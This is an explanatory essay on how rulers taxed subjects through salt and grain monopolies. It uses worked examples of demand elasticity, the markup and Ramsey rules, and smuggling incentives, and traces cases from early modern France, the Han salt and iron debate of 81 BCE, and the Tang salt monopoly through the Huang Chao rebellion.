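# State monopolies on salt and grain as a way of taxing subject populations

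## How a ruler raises money from a good that people cannot do without

Under a salt monopoly, only the state or sellers it licenses may make or sell salt. Chinese dynasties ran such monopolies from the Han period onwards, the kings of France ran one from the fourteenth century until the Revolution, and the British ran one in Bengal. Many other rulers taxed salt by weight, with or without taking over the trade. *The Political Costs of Taxation* (Davoine, Enguehard and Kolesnikov, 2025) lists Venice, Spain, Poland, Russia and the Ottoman Empire among the states that had a salt tax. Most of the people who paid were a subject population, in the sense that they had no say in setting the tax. In the twentieth century the Soviet government applied a related method to grain, the staple food of its population. As the buyer, the state took grain from the peasants at prices far below its worth, so the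 tax fell on the growers.

Early modern governments mostly did not know their subjects' incomes, and they lacked land registers good enough to tax property by its value. A tax included in the price of salt avoided both problems, because people paid it when they bought salt and nobody had to assess anything. *The Political Costs of Tax Enforcement* (Davoine, Enguehard and Kolesnikov, 2026) explains the choice of salt in roughly these terms. Everyone bought it, and it kept for years in a warehouse and travelled well. It came only from certain coasts, mines and springs, so guards could watch the supply. A few sites on the Atlantic coast supplied the whole high-tax region of northern France, according to *Mapping the Grandes Gabelles in Early Modern France* (Davoine, Enguehard and colleagues, 2026). Most of that salt went by water, and its cost at each royal store rose with the distance from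 a navigable river.

### What the body needs and what people use

The World Health Organization's *Sodium reduction* (2025) estimates that the average adult takes in 4,310 milligrams of sodium a day, equal to 10.78 grams of salt. WHO advises less than 2,000 milligrams, or 5 grams of salt. Both figures are far above the minimum the body needs, which WHO's *Guideline* (2012) on sodium intake calls "not well defined" and puts at as little as 200 to 500 milligrams of sodium, or 0.5 to 1.25 grams of salt. In 2019 the European Food Safety Authority did not set an average requirement because it lacked the evidence. It called 2.0 grams of sodium a day safe and adequate, according to the European Commission's list of dietary recommendations.

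Heat usually adds little to the minimum amount of salt a person needs. According to WHO, people who move to a hot, humid place adapt within days and then lose little sodium in sweat. Hard labour in extreme heat causes appreciable losses, but most people replace them through ordinary food.

The average adult today eats roughly nine to twenty-two times the minimum amount of salt the body needs, and past consumption was not very different. French law in the high-tax region required people to buy one minot of salt, about 49 kilograms, for every fourteen persons over the age of eight. This came to 9.6 grams a person a day and covered only cooking and the table. Households needed more for curing meat and fish and for their livestock. The historian Samuel Adshead held that most diets contain all the salt a person requires and that the extra is a relish, according to *Salt and Civilisation*, the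 London Review of Books' review of his history of salt.

People need about a gram of salt a day, and much of that is already in their food, so a salt tax falls mostly on salt used beyond that need. Before refrigeration, households had few ways other than salting to preserve pork through the winter. This probably did more than the body's need for salt to make demand inelastic, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

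### Four ways of collecting

A ruler can charge a duty on salt at the source. Officers at the salt pans, mines or brine wells collect a set amount per kilo before the salt leaves, and merchants then trade it freely. This method needs few officers where salt comes from a handful of guarded sites, but it works badly on a long coast where any villager with a pot can boil seawater.

Under state sale, the ruler buys salt from its makers and resells it at a price the ruler chooses. The tax is the difference between that price and the cost. The state does not have to make any salt itself. In France, private producers made the sea salt, but people in the high-tax region could legally buy it only at royal outlets.

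A ruler short of staff can leave the selling to licensed merchants or to a tax farmer, a private contractor who pays a fixed sum for the right to collect a tax and keeps the surplus. The treasury then knows its revenue in advance, while the contractor bears the risk of poor sales and has a strong incentive to chase smugglers. The French lease that ran from 1663 to 1672 brought the crown 13.8 million livres a year. In exchange, the ruler gives up the contractor's profit. Smuggling still reduces the treasury's revenue eventually, because a contractor who expects it will offer less for the next lease.

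Under compulsory purchase, the law requires each household to buy a set quantity from the state. In the stricter French districts, officials divided a total among the taxpayers, delivered the salt on a fixed date and collected the money. Davoine and colleagues conclude that the *gabelle*, the French salt tax, there "effectively functioned as a direct tax". A duty at the source requires a ruler to know where salt comes from, whereas compulsory purchase requires a list of who lives in each village. Some states used salt as a basis for counting their populations, according to *A history of salt* (1994). Rulers also combined methods, and the French crown used royal outlets, tax farmers and compulsory purchase at the same time.

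### Why revenue keeps rising with the price

In a hypothetical district, every household has five people, and salt costs the ruler 1 coin a kilo to make and carry. If the ruler sells it at cost, a household buys 20 kilos a year, about 11 grams a person a day. If every fourfold rise in the price halves what a household buys, its yearly purchases in kilos are 20 divided by the square root of the price in coins.

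| Price per kilo (coins) | Kilos per household | Grams per person per day | Household spends (coins) | Ruler gains after costs (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11.0 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 40 | 30 |
| 9 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 60 | 53 |
| 16 | 5 | 2.7 | 80 | 75 |
| 25 | 4 | 2.2 | 100 | 96 |

Each price rise brings in more money, although households buy less salt. Even at 25 coins, they get more than the WHO's estimate of the minimum the body needs, but by then they have probably given up ham and salted fish.

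Economists describe the response by the elasticity of demand, e, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each one per cent change in price. In the example it is −0.5. Write p for the price, c for the cost of a kilo and q for the quantity sold, so that the ruler gains (p − c)q. A small increase in the price earns a little more on every kilo that people still buy, and loses p − c on every kilo that they stop buying. The gain is at its greatest when these two effects are equal, which happens when

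(p − c)/p = 1/|e|

Under the standard markup rule for a monopolist, the markup as a share of the price equals 1/|e|, where |e| is the size of the price elasticity of demand. If |e| is 2, the markup is half the price, so salt that costs 1 coin should sell for 2. When |e| is below 1, no price satisfies the rule, because the markup would have to exceed the price itself (if |e| is 0.5, it would have to be twice the price). A further price increase then always earns more than it loses, so the rule sets no upper limit on the price.

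Davoine and colleagues roughly estimate how demand for salt responded to price in eighteenth-century France, using a method that the former finance minister Jacques Necker published in 1784. On their figures, a price cut of 38 per cent in the high-tax region would have raised consumption by about 24 per cent, and the crown's salt revenue would still have fallen by 13 per cent. That implies a price elasticity of about a half. The estimate relies on Necker's assumptions, since nobody observed the response, and it concerns legal sales, which smuggling was already reducing.

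### What stops the price from rising

The markup rule sets no limit on the price, so the limit must come from something else, and poverty is the most obvious candidate. Once a household spends all its spare money on salt, a ten per cent rise in the price makes it buy about ten per cent less, and the ruler's takings from it stop growing. The elasticity of 0.5 in the example therefore holds only until the poorest buyers run out of money, after which demand becomes more elastic.

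Smuggling sets in earlier. Demand for salt can stay inelastic while demand for legal salt collapses, as when a neighbour sells the same salt at half the price. The markup rule applies to legal sales, so for a ruler whose border is easy to smuggle across, the relevant elasticity can be well above 1.

Whether people smuggle salt depends on the profit. A smuggler earns the difference between the legal price and the price across the border on each kilo he carries, minus the cost of transport and the expected penalty, which is the chance of capture times the cost of being caught. In the invented district, suppose salt sells legally for 9 coins a kilo and for 1 coin across the border. The price difference on a 20-kilo load is 160 coins. If the journey costs the smuggler 20 coins in time and food, and he runs a one-in-ten risk of a punishment he would pay 300 coins to avoid, the expected penalty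 is 30 coins. That leaves 110 coins, which he shares with his customers by undercutting the legal price. If the ruler charged 3 coins a kilo, the same trip would lose him 10 coins. Smuggling is profitable only if the legal price is above 3.5 coins.

This calculation also suggests why salt laws so often carried savage punishments. To stop this man at a legal price of 9 while catching only one carrier in ten, the ruler needs a punishment that the man considers as bad as losing 1,400 coins. If his household lives on 400 coins a year, he could not pay a fine that large, so the ruler has to hire more guards, lower the price, or threaten the man's liberty or life. Threats deter him only to the extent that judges carry them out, and Davoine and colleagues report that French magistrates before the mid-eighteenth century often did not.

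In the high-tax region of France, tax made up 84 per cent of the final price of salt and production only 3 per cent, which made a cheap, bulky good worth smuggling. Davoine and colleagues cite historical estimates that about 80 per cent of the salt bought in untaxed Brittany was smuggled into the neighbouring provinces and that tax agents intercepted a tenth of the traffic. Their 2026 paper also presents some evidence that smuggling was worth the risk only above a certain price gap. After the crown set up special courts for smugglers around 1740, violent clashes over salt increased along the border, but only where the gap exceeded about 36 livres a minot, which they interpret as the threshold. They counted clashes because they could not count smuggling itself, and they concede that they cannot formally show that a smaller gap would have ended the violence on the worst stretches.

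The remaining limit on the price is revolt, which a demand curve does not show. People may keep buying salt at a price they hate, so revenue can stay high until they riot, and a ruler who watches only revenue has no good way to see this coming.

### Ramsey's rule and the poor

A modern economist might defend the salt tax as efficient. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, Frank Ramsey (1927) asked which taxes on goods raise a given sum with the least loss of wellbeing. He found that they should reduce the quantity of every taxed good in the same proportion. For small taxes, the rate on each good should therefore be proportional to the sum of 1/(elasticity of demand) and 1/(elasticity of supply). If producers can easily make more of a good, the supply term is close to zero. Suppose this is true of both salt and cloth, and the elasticity of demand is 0.5 for salt and 2 for cloth, ignoring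 signs. A 4 per cent tax on salt and a 1 per cent tax on cloth each reduce purchases by 2 per cent, so under Ramsey's rule the ruler taxes salt at four times the rate. Ramsey wrote that if demand or supply for some good does not respond to price at all, "the whole of the revenue should be collected off it".

Joseph Stiglitz's *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* (2015) finds "something distinctly unpleasant" in Ramsey's rule that governments should tax goods more heavily when demand for them is inelastic. Such goods tend to be necessities, so the rule puts the highest rates on what the poor buy. Ramsey could ignore this because he assumed that everybody was identical. But if everybody were identical, Stiglitz points out, the government could charge each person the same lump sum and distort nobody's choices. Governments tax goods instead because a lump sum falls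 so heavily on the poor, and Ramsey's assumption leaves out that reason.

I think the objection succeeds against the efficiency defence, but early modern rulers had another reason to tax salt, which was that their treasuries could not observe people's incomes.

 

A ruler who raised money from a necessity also had a monopolist's motives. Stiglitz notes that a monopolist selling many goods would set prices much like those under Ramsey's tax rule, so a monopolist and a government following that rule can look alike from outside. Unlike a monopolist, a government that cared about its people would also consider who pays.

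A salt tax comes close to a head tax, which takes the same sum from every person, because the rich eat little more salt than the poor. At 9 coins a kilo, a household in the invented district spends 60 coins a year on salt. That is 30 per cent of an income of 200 coins, but only 3 per cent of an income of 2,000 if a rich household buys the same amount. Real burdens were usually smaller. Davoine and colleagues estimate that compulsory purchases in the French high-tax region cost 6.4 per cent of annual wages on average.

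Unlike a head tax, a salt tax can be partly avoided by salting less meat or buying from a smuggler. Compulsory purchase takes away most of that choice, because a household that has already paid for its year's salt has little use for more, however cheap. French officials therefore imposed the strictest purchase requirements along the borders where salt prices differed most, since smuggled salt saved buyers the most money there.

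## The Han salt and iron monopolies and the court debate of 81 BCE

The *Guanzi* contains an early Chinese case for taxing salt, supported by figures. This collection of essays is named after Guan Zhong, a minister of the coastal state of Qi in the seventh century BCE, and many of the essays are conversations between him and his ruler, Duke Huan. In chapter 72, which Chinese Notes' *Guanzi* gives in Chinese, the duke suggests taxing buildings, trees, livestock and finally people. Guan Zhong objects that owners would pull down the buildings, fell the trees and slaughter the animals, and that a tax on people would make them conceal the facts, presumably about how many lived in each house. He advises the duke to take charge of the mountains and the seas instead, meaning iron and salt.

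### The sum in the *Guanzi*

Guan Zhong estimates that a man eats about five *sheng* of salt a month, a woman three and a child two (a *sheng* was about a fifth of a litre). In a large state, ten million inhabitants use a million *sheng* a day, so adding 2 cash, a small copper coin, to the price of each *sheng* would raise 2 million cash a day, or 60 million a month. He says an open head tax of 30 cash a month would raise 30 million.

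The salt figures are consistent, since a million *sheng* a day among ten million people is 3 *sheng* a month each, close to the average of the three rations. But the Chinese text puts the number of taxable persons at nine million, who at 30 cash each would pay 270 million. One million taxpayers would give the 30 million that Guan Zhong uses, so a copyist probably introduced the nine. A few lines later he taxes iron tools in the same way. A surcharge of 1 cash each on thirty needles, or 6 cash each on five knives, equals one person's head tax of 30 cash. The text has another error for ploughshares, where it gives a surcharge of 7 cash each on three, which makes 21. A surcharge of 10 cash would make 30, and the characters for seven and ten looked much alike in Han script.

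With one million taxpayers, the comparison comes out as follows.

| | Open head tax | Salt surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| People who pay | 1 million | 10 million |
| Each pays per month | 30 cash | 6 cash on average |
| The ruler receives per month | 30 million cash | 60 million cash |

The surcharge raises twice as much as the head tax because ten times as many people pay a fifth as much each. A family therefore pays more. A man, a woman and three children use 14 *sheng* of salt a month and pay 28 cash, whereas a group of five would owe 15 cash on average under the head tax. Guan Zhong recommends the surcharge because it causes less trouble. People would cry out if the duke announced a levy on adults and children, but nobody can avoid the charge on salt. He also claims that the ruler would gain a hundredfold, although his own figures support only a doubling.

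The sum also assumes that people buy as much salt after the surcharge as before. At the end of the chapter, Guan Zhong explains how a state without a coast could buy salt from a neighbour at 15 cash per 100 *sheng* and have its officials resell it at 100. If 15 was roughly the untaxed price, a surcharge of 2 cash a *sheng* would raise the price of 100 *sheng* about fourteenfold, to 215 cash. With the elasticity of about a half that Davoine and colleagues' French figures imply, people would buy about a quarter as much salt, and the duke would receive some 16 million cash a month, well short of the head tax. If 100 *sheng* already cost 100 cash, the price would triple and he would receive about 35 million. An estimate from eighteenth-century France does not establish how villagers in Qi would have responded, especially to so large a price rise, but most of the gain over the head tax could disappear.

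Three *sheng* of salt a month is roughly 600 to 750 grams, or 20 to 25 grams a day, about twice what an average adult eats now. Pickling and salted fish may account for the difference, or the writer may have exaggerated consumption to raise the projected revenue.

Guan Zhong died in 645 BCE and almost certainly wrote none of the *Guanzi*. According to the publisher of W. Allyn Rickett's English translation, the surviving text consists of about seventy-six anonymous essays from the fifth to the first century BCE, which the Han scholar Liu Xiang put into their present form in about 26 BCE. *The Historical Context*, a chapter of *How China Escaped Shock Therapy*, places the work before the Qin unification of China in 221 BCE but notes that scholars dispute the date. According to *Guanzi (text)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Rickett and a few others assign some chapters to the Han dynasty, which began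 in 206 BCE, whereas Masayuki Sato prefers a date shortly before the unification for most of the work.

The date matters because a salt chapter written before the Han would be a proposal that Han officials could have followed, while a later one might be a defence of a monopoly that already existed. The chapter mentions an "iron office", the Han name for its own establishments, but this does not settle the date, because earlier states, especially Qin, also had officials in charge of iron.

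### Why Emperor Wu took over salt and iron

Emperor Wu (reigned 141 to 87 BCE) fought a long war against the Xiongnu, nomads who raided the northern frontier. Schlager Group's *Huan Kuan* attributes the monopolies on salt, iron and liquor to the cost of that war. Much of the cost came from transporting food. According to a history of grain transport on the Chinese Text Project, the court sent more than 100,000 people to wall and garrison Shuofang, on land taken from the Xiongnu, and the supply lines burdened the whole country east of the mountains. On the road to the south-west, which was over a thousand *li* (about 400 kilometres) long, porters set out with more than ten *zhong* of grain for every *dan* that arrived. A *zhong* was usually reckoned as 6.4 *dan*, so over 98 per cent was lost on the way. That is hard to believe for a walk of a few weeks, but even a much smaller loss would have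 made a distant garrison very expensive.

Private families meanwhile were making fortunes from salt and iron. Critics of the monopoly later recalled that producers had once paid tax on the output they declared. Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese iron, points out in *Technology as seen through the case of ferrous metallurgy in Han China* that these producers could easily understate their output, and that Han officials had little experience of taxing anything but farming. The court therefore took over both industries. Wagner dates the decision to 117 BCE, while other accounts give 119.

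Sima Qian, the court historian of the time, gives the terms in the economic chapter of his *Records of the Grand Historian*. Two officials, the salt maker Dongguo Xianyang and the ironmaster Kong Jin, proposed that the state recruit people to boil salt at their own expense with government equipment. The state would give each of them a *laopen*, which some commentators read as the boiling pan alone and others as the pan together with rations or a wage. Anyone who boiled salt or cast iron tools privately would forfeit his equipment and wear an iron fetter on his left foot. The two men then toured the empire to set up the monopoly offices and appointed wealthy salt and iron producers to run them.

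*salt monopoly in ancient china* (2012), an unsigned blog post, describes the salt boilers as mostly landless peasants whom the state drafted and required to hand over all the salt they made. Sima Qian's wording suggests recruitment more than conscription, though landless men may have seen little difference. In either case, the state left the boiling to others and made its money by reselling the salt.

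The state went further with iron and ran the works itself. Wagner reports that it took managers and skilled men from the private ironworks and used convicts, and perhaps peasants doing compulsory labour service, for the other work. By 2 CE there were 48 iron offices, each with at least one ironworks. Archaeologists have found many of these works just outside city walls, where the furnaces burned fuel that townspeople also needed and the ore probably had to come a long way. Wagner thinks officials chose these sites because they were easier to administer, and perhaps also to keep watch on the convicts.

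It is uncertain how well the ban on private production worked, and the evidence concerns iron. A blast furnace that sold to a large market was impossible to hide. Small village smelters were much easier to hide, but they seem to disappear from the archaeological record in the early Han, which Wagner takes as a sign that the ban may have reached them too. He allows that later finds could overturn this. He also suggests that the state may at first have undercut illegal producers on price, because its accounts probably treated convict labour as free. A similar test for salt would be difficult because salt boiling needs only a pan and a fire.

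### The debate of 81 BCE

In 81 BCE Emperor Zhao, Wu's young successor, ordered his ministers to ask scholars from the provinces what troubled the people. The scholars asked the court to abolish the monopolies on salt, iron and liquor, together with "equalising distribution", a system under which officials transported and resold goods between regions. The government's chief speaker was the Lord Grand Secretary, Sang Hongyang, a merchant's son who had managed much of Emperor Wu's finances.

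Wagner dates the compilation of the *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, the record of the debate, to between 74 and 49 BCE, at least seven years after the event. Its compiler, Huan Kuan, was a Confucian scholar like the critics, and he worked partly from minutes, according to Shine's *盐铁论 Discourses on Salt and Iron*. By then the regent Huo Guang had executed Sang as a traitor, in 80 BCE. In the opening chapter the scholars speak both first and last. The book is therefore most trustworthy where it helps the officials, and where an official fails to answer a charge, Huan Kuan may have left the answer out.

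In the translation in ChinaX's *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, Sang begins by arguing that the court created the monopolies to pay for frontier defence, because the Xiongnu kept raiding, the forts and signal stations needed garrisons, and revenue had fallen short. Abolishing them, he says, would leave soldiers on the walls hungry and cold. "How else do they expect to provide for them?" he asks. The scholars reply that a benevolent ruler has no enemies and so needs no such spending. They add that the long campaigns are why soldiers suffer abroad and families labour at home.

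The scholars' reply gives no workable plan for feeding a garrison next winter. Sang shows that the state needed money, but not that the money should come from salt. The obvious alternative was a higher land tax. The scholars praise the ancient kings for taking only a tenth of the harvest, but the Han land tax was then a thirtieth, so their ideal would have tripled it. Nobody in the opening chapter proposes raising it. Wagner observes that most of the criticism seems to have come from provincial agricultural interests, and landowners would have paid much of any increase.

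Sang also defends the whole system for keeping prices steady. A bureau in the capital bought goods when they were cheap and sold them when they were dear, which he says prevented merchants from speculating. Stores from equalising distribution and the public granaries had recently fed the troops and relieved a famine in Qi and Zhao. The scholars say that officials in these offices demanded goods that people did not produce, so farmers had to sell their crops cheaply to obtain them. They say officials also cornered the market, prices soared, and traders on good terms with the officials bought low and sold high.

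Both accounts could be true of the same bureau in different years, since a bureau that can buy up goods in a glut can also corner the market. Huan Kuan had little reason to invent the famine relief, so it is fairly good evidence in favor of public stores. It does little to justify the salt monopoly, because salt prices depend far less on the harvest than grain prices do, and a government can fill granaries without controlling salt.

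Control of the magnates was probably the officials' better argument. Before the monopoly, they say, a single family might gather more than a thousand workers in remote mountains and marshes, most of them bandits who had abandoned their ancestors' graves. The government could reasonably fear a private workforce of that size. The monopoly transferred the workers to the state, but many of the rich men became its managers. The scholars describe the managers' luxury. According to Wagner, the officials do not deny it and argue instead that wealth naturally accompanies high office. The policy made the magnates less dangerous but did not protect their customers from high prices.

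The scholars' complaints about tools and prices appear in chapter 36 of the book. Esson Gale's English version stops at chapter 28, as Bodde notes in *Huan K'uan*, a review of a Russian translation. The scholars say that state tools are hard and brittle, that buyers cannot choose between good and bad ones, and that the officers in charge are often away from their posts. Salt and iron are so expensive, they say, that some of the poorest "till with wooden implements" and eat their food without salt. They also complain that when the iron offices cannot sell their tools, they sometimes allot them to households as compulsory purchases.

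The officials answer that convicts and master craftsmen, with ample materials and proper equipment, make better iron than tired villagers with little time to spare. This is plausible for smelting, where large furnaces had advantages, but the scholars are talking mostly about distribution. They remember smiths who carried tools to the fields in the busy season, took grain or old tools in exchange, and sometimes sold on credit. A farmer could be worse off with better iron if he had to pay in coin at a distant office that might be closed when he arrived. The sites of the ironworks lend the scholars some support, because the state put its furnaces where officials could supervise them, far from ore and charcoal, which was not the cheapest way to make tools.

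The passage gives no salt prices and no count of the people who went without salt, so the size of the burden on households is unknown. If some families really did eat unsalted food, they were so poor that even their demand for salt was elastic.

The scholars' deeper objection was moral. They held that a government that runs monopolies competes with its own people for profit, and they quoted a warning that when princes delight in profit, ministers become mean, minor officers greedy, and the people thieves. This objection would apply even to a monopoly that sold cheap salt and excellent ploughs. The scholars also distrusted private trade and wanted people back on the land, whereas Sang defended merchants as necessary for distributing the country's goods. The economist Schefold, writing on the *Discourses*, finds that both sides recognised that markets can organise themselves, and that both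 regarded them as an instrument that politics can and must control.

### What changed

The emperor kept the monopolies on salt and iron. Hayward (2022), who translated part of the opening chapter, reports that the emperor abolished the liquor monopoly and reduced some of the labour and conscription requirements. According to the *Discourses*, the court also closed the iron offices in the region around the capital. The liquor monopoly dated only from 98 BCE and was probably the easiest to give up, since any household with spare grain could brew and the state could hardly monitor them all.

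The monopolies also survived Sang's execution the next year. The court abolished them in 44 BCE but restored them three years later. Wagner thinks the court abolished them on principle and restored them out of practical need, because handing a major industry to private owners overnight upsets the whole economy. The lost revenue may have been another reason to restore them.

Wang Mang, who seized the throne and ruled from 9 to 23 CE, enforced the monopolies harshly, yet private iron producers openly broke the law. The restored Han dynasty, which began in 25 CE, seems to have kept the state ironworks running while allowing private ones. It revived the monopolies in 85 and dropped them again in 88. By then powerful provincial families had taken over much of the central government's authority, which made a ban on private salt and iron hard to enforce. A lasting salt monopoly returned only in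 758, under the Tang dynasty, whose officials let licensed merchants transport and sell most of the salt.

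## The Tang salt monopoly and the Huang Chao rebellion, 758–884

The Tang dynasty, which took power in 618, had no salt monopoly for its first 140 years. Its early emperors accepted an old ideal that a ruler should leave the products of nature open to everyone. Hino points out in *Government Monopoly on Salt in T'ang in the Period Before the Enforcement* that they could also afford to do so because they spent little. By the middle of the eighth century, spending had grown to perhaps ten times its level in the 630s, largely because the state had replaced a part-time militia with professional soldiers. An official proposed a salt monopoly in 721, but the court preferred to raise direct taxes.

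### Why the land taxes failed

Farming households owed most of the direct taxes, in grain, cloth and labour, which officials assessed using registers of who lived where. At the end of 755 An Lushan, a frontier general, rebelled in the north-east, and the fighting drove large numbers of farmers off the land. Five provinces had supplied most of the revenue. Hebei fell to the rebels, and in Henan the military governors who were supposed to fight them kept the taxes for their own troops. That left Huainan and the two Jiangnan provinces, around the lower Yangtze. The war had closed the Grand Canal, so boats carried their goods up the Yangtze and Han rivers, and porters took them over the mountains to the court.

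Yan Zhenqing, a loyal prefect in Hebei, controlled only three prefectures and had run out of money. On a subordinate's advice he took over the salt of a coastal district, set up sales stations along the Yellow River and had each prefecture sell at a fixed price. Diwu Qi (also written Di Wuqi), who served on the staff of an allied prefect, saw how much money this raised. He won an audience with the emperor in 756 and became the first salt commissioner. One respected chronicle dates the national monopoly to 756, but Hino argues for early 758 because Diwu needed time to survey the saltworks and draft the rules.

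Under those rules, the commissioner licensed the salt makers and exempted them from labour service. In return they had to sell him everything they made. Government offices then sold the salt to the public, and anyone who made or sold it privately faced punishment. Diwu added a tax of 100 cash, which raised the price of a *dou* of salt (about 7 kilos) from 10 cash to 110. The tax was 91 per cent of what the buyer paid, compared with 84 per cent in the high-tax region of France a thousand years later.

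Diwu's system raised only about 400,000 strings of a thousand cash in the eastern provinces in 764, probably its best year. At 100 cash a *dou*, that was the tax on about 28,000 tonnes of salt. Even if only 20 million people lived in those provinces, they bought an average of less than 4 grams each a day from the state. Some probably cut back after the price rose elevenfold, but many must have found salt elsewhere, or officials must have kept part of the money.

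### Liu Yan's reform

In 765 the court divided the administration of its finances into an eastern and a western half and gave the eastern half to Liu Yan, who had twice held the salt post briefly. He kept the state's exclusive right to buy from the makers and gave up its shops. Officials at the works bought salt at 10 cash a *dou*, added the tax, and sold it wholesale to merchants at 110. The merchants paid for transport, sold wherever they liked and set their own retail prices. Liu Yan withdrew salt officials from every district that made no salt, because he thought people suffered more when they had to deal with more officials.

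Merchants had little reason to carry salt to remote mountain districts, and those who did could charge whatever they liked. Liu Yan therefore stored government salt there and released it at a fixed price when the market price rose too far. The treasury also profited from these sales. Liu Yan also sent agents to advise salt makers, since rain weakened the brine and dust spoiled the salt during droughts.

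Liu Yan set up thirteen patrol offices, most of them north of the Huai river in Henan or along the canal. Their first task was to stop illicit sales, and Hino notes that smugglers already travelled in strong armed bands. The offices also collected and guarded salt money, and hired fast runners to report prices from distant markets within a few days. Liu Yan used these reports and the salt money to buy grain where it was cheap and sell it where harvests had failed.

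The arrangement suited a government that held only part of its territory. The court controlled the coast of Huainan and Jiangnan, where the salt came from, but not the taxes of Henan, where much of it went. Merchants paid the tax when they bought salt on the coast, before they entered a governor's territory, and recovered it in the price they charged there. Even if the governor forwarded no grain or cloth, the people under him still contributed to the treasury. After a revolt in 776, about twenty of Henan's thirty or so prefectures sent the court no direct taxes, and Liu Yan used surplus funds to cover the gap.

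The governors responded by taxing the salt themselves. They charged tolls on merchants' boats and added surcharges, which raised the retail price and cut into the court's sales. Liu Yan banned both practices, and the patrol offices, several of them named after the governors' territories, had to enforce the ban.

The method failed where a governor had his own salt. The Li family, who had hereditary control of twelve prefectures in and around the Shandong peninsula, ran a separate monopoly that earned them more than 700,000 strings a year and helped maintain their army. Emperor Xianzong defeated them in 819 and sent officials to take over the salt. He died the next year, and in 822 the court gave up its sales stations there and settled for a share of the proceeds.

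### How much it raised

Salt brought in about 600,000 strings from the east in Liu Yan's first year. By 779 the total had passed 6 million, nearly half of the central government's revenue of about 12 million. One chronicle puts the share at two-thirds, which Hino treats as a slip for "over half".

Salt sales alone can hardly explain this tenfold rise, because Hino finds that the official price stayed at 110 cash throughout. At a tax of 100 cash a *dou*, six million strings would represent sales of about 420,000 tonnes. The 53 million or so people counted in the census of 755, including those in provinces that the court no longer controlled, would each have had to buy nearly 22 grams a day. In *唐代淮南地區食鹽的生產和銷售*, a study of salt in Tang Huainan, Zhu (朱) puts the yearly output of the region's two great salt directorates at about a million *shi* (ten *dou* make a *shi*), which would yield a million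 strings in tax. Another record gives just over a million strings for fourteen of Liu Yan's works together.

Hino suggests that the rest came partly from government salt that officials sold far inland and partly from the profits of Liu Yan's well-informed grain trading. Some of the 6 million may therefore not have come from salt.

Salt's share of revenue also depends on which revenue is counted. Yokoyama (横山) writes in *唐代の塩商*, a study of the Tang salt merchants, that the monopoly was meant to yield about 20 per cent of treasury income. Both figures could be right if he counts what the provinces kept as well as what reached the court, since 6 million would be a fifth of 30 million. Salt mattered most to the court, which had few other sources of money that a governor could not cut off.

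Salt revenue paid for soldiers, official salaries and the palace. It also paid the boatmen who helped bring southern grain to the capital on the Grand Canal, which Liu Yan had reopened. Earlier officials had used unpaid labour on the boats, but Liu Yan could not, because the war had left few people living along the canal. In 780, under a new emperor, he was removed from office and then put to death, but his method remained in use for centuries.

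### Higher prices and harsher laws

According to Kapusuzoğlu's study of the Tang salt tax, *Çin’de İşlevsel Bir Vergi Ürünü* (2024), officials raised the tax but kept paying salt makers the same amount. Almost all of each price increase was therefore tax.

| Date | Official price per *dou* (cash) | Per kilo (cash) | Multiple of the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 758 | 10 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 758 | 110 | 16 | 11 |
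| 788 | 310 | 44 | 31 |
| Later, salt from the two northern lakes | 370 | 53 | 37 |

In 788 the tax on one *shi* of salt, a 70-kilo load, rose from 1,000 cash to 3,000. If the elasticity of demand was about a half, as in eighteenth-century France, sales would have fallen by some 40 per cent, and without smuggling the tax would still have brought in nearly 80 per cent more. But the increase also tripled the most that a smuggler and his customers could share by avoiding the tax. Before 758 the whole load had sold for 100 cash, so nobody had any reason to smuggle it.

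Suppose each member of a family of five used 10 grams of salt a day at the old price, or about 18 kilos a year for the family. With the same elasticity, the family would buy only 3 kilos a year at 370 cash a *dou*, or 1.6 grams per person a day. That is a little above WHO's estimate of the bodily minimum, but far too little for pickling vegetables or preserving fish. Most families who could find smuggled salt probably bought it.

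Legal salt could also put villagers in debt. Few had coin, according to Yokoyama, so many bought on credit and pledged land or household members as security, and both tended to end up in the merchants' hands. The merchants were often great landowners who were exempt from other burdens. They also profited when they paid for salt with goods such as silk, because the goods were credited at more than their market price. Officials called this "inflated valuation", and it made the revenue look larger in the accounts than it was.

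Local officials had good reason to push salt sales. In 837 a prefect of Suzhou won promotion to military governor after doubling his prefecture's salt proceeds. By the 850s officials across much of the south and east were designating wealthy families as local salt merchants. According to a letter from that decade in the collected works of the poet Du Mu, abuses had brought the arrangement close to collapse. Hino thinks that such families had a fixed quota to sell, as they did under the next major dynasty, the Song. Well-connected merchants could keep rivals out, while other families might be given quotas they did not want.

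The court answered smuggling with heavier punishments. Under Xianzong, who reigned from 805 to 820, anyone who stole and sold one *shi* of salt from the two northern lakes faced death. At a price of 370 cash a *dou*, the tax on that amount was about 3.6 strings. The court later announced that it would also punish people who used private salt. Kapusuzoğlu reports that the number of smugglers still grew.

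One reason may be that the death penalty stops deterring a smuggler from further crimes once he has committed a capital offence. A man carrying 70 kilos faces no worse punishment if he carries 700 or kills the patrolman who stops him, and joining a larger armed group lowers his chance of capture. The law thus discouraged people from smuggling alone and gave those who persisted a reason to travel in bands.

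### The risings of Wang Xianzhi and Huang Chao

Severe famine struck in the 870s. In about 874 Wang Xianzhi, who had smuggled salt since his youth, gathered a force in the plains near the lower Yellow River and seized the surrounding district. Huang Chao joined him in 875. Huang's family had sold salt for generations, and the *Old Book of Tang*, an official history, describes him as a salt dealer. That description alone does not show that he broke the law, though Kapusuzoğlu treats both men as leaders among the private sellers. Legal and illegal trade overlapped, because a licensed merchant could easily sell untaxed salt alongside taxed salt.

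The rebellion spread quickly, and some government units joined it. The court tried to buy Wang off with an official post, and he was inclined to accept. The court had offered Huang nothing. He quarreled furiously with Wang and beat him, and they divided their forces. Government troops killed Wang in 878. Huang marched south and sacked the port of Guangzhou in 879. He then turned north, took the capital Chang'an around the end of 880 and proclaimed himself emperor of a new dynasty, the Qi. He held the city for about two years. By 884 he had lost nearly all his men, and according to the *New Book of Tang*, completed in 1060, he had his nephew behead him to avoid being captured alive.

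### Did the monopoly cause the rebellion?

Nakazato (中里, 2011) blames the salt tax for the Tang government's fall in the title of his paper, *An optimal tax that destroyed the government*. Salt fits Ramsey's rule for optimal taxation because its buyers respond so little to price. Kapusuzoğlu argues more cautiously that the salt tax relieved one crisis and helped bring about another, and she counts it as only one cause of the dynasty's fall.

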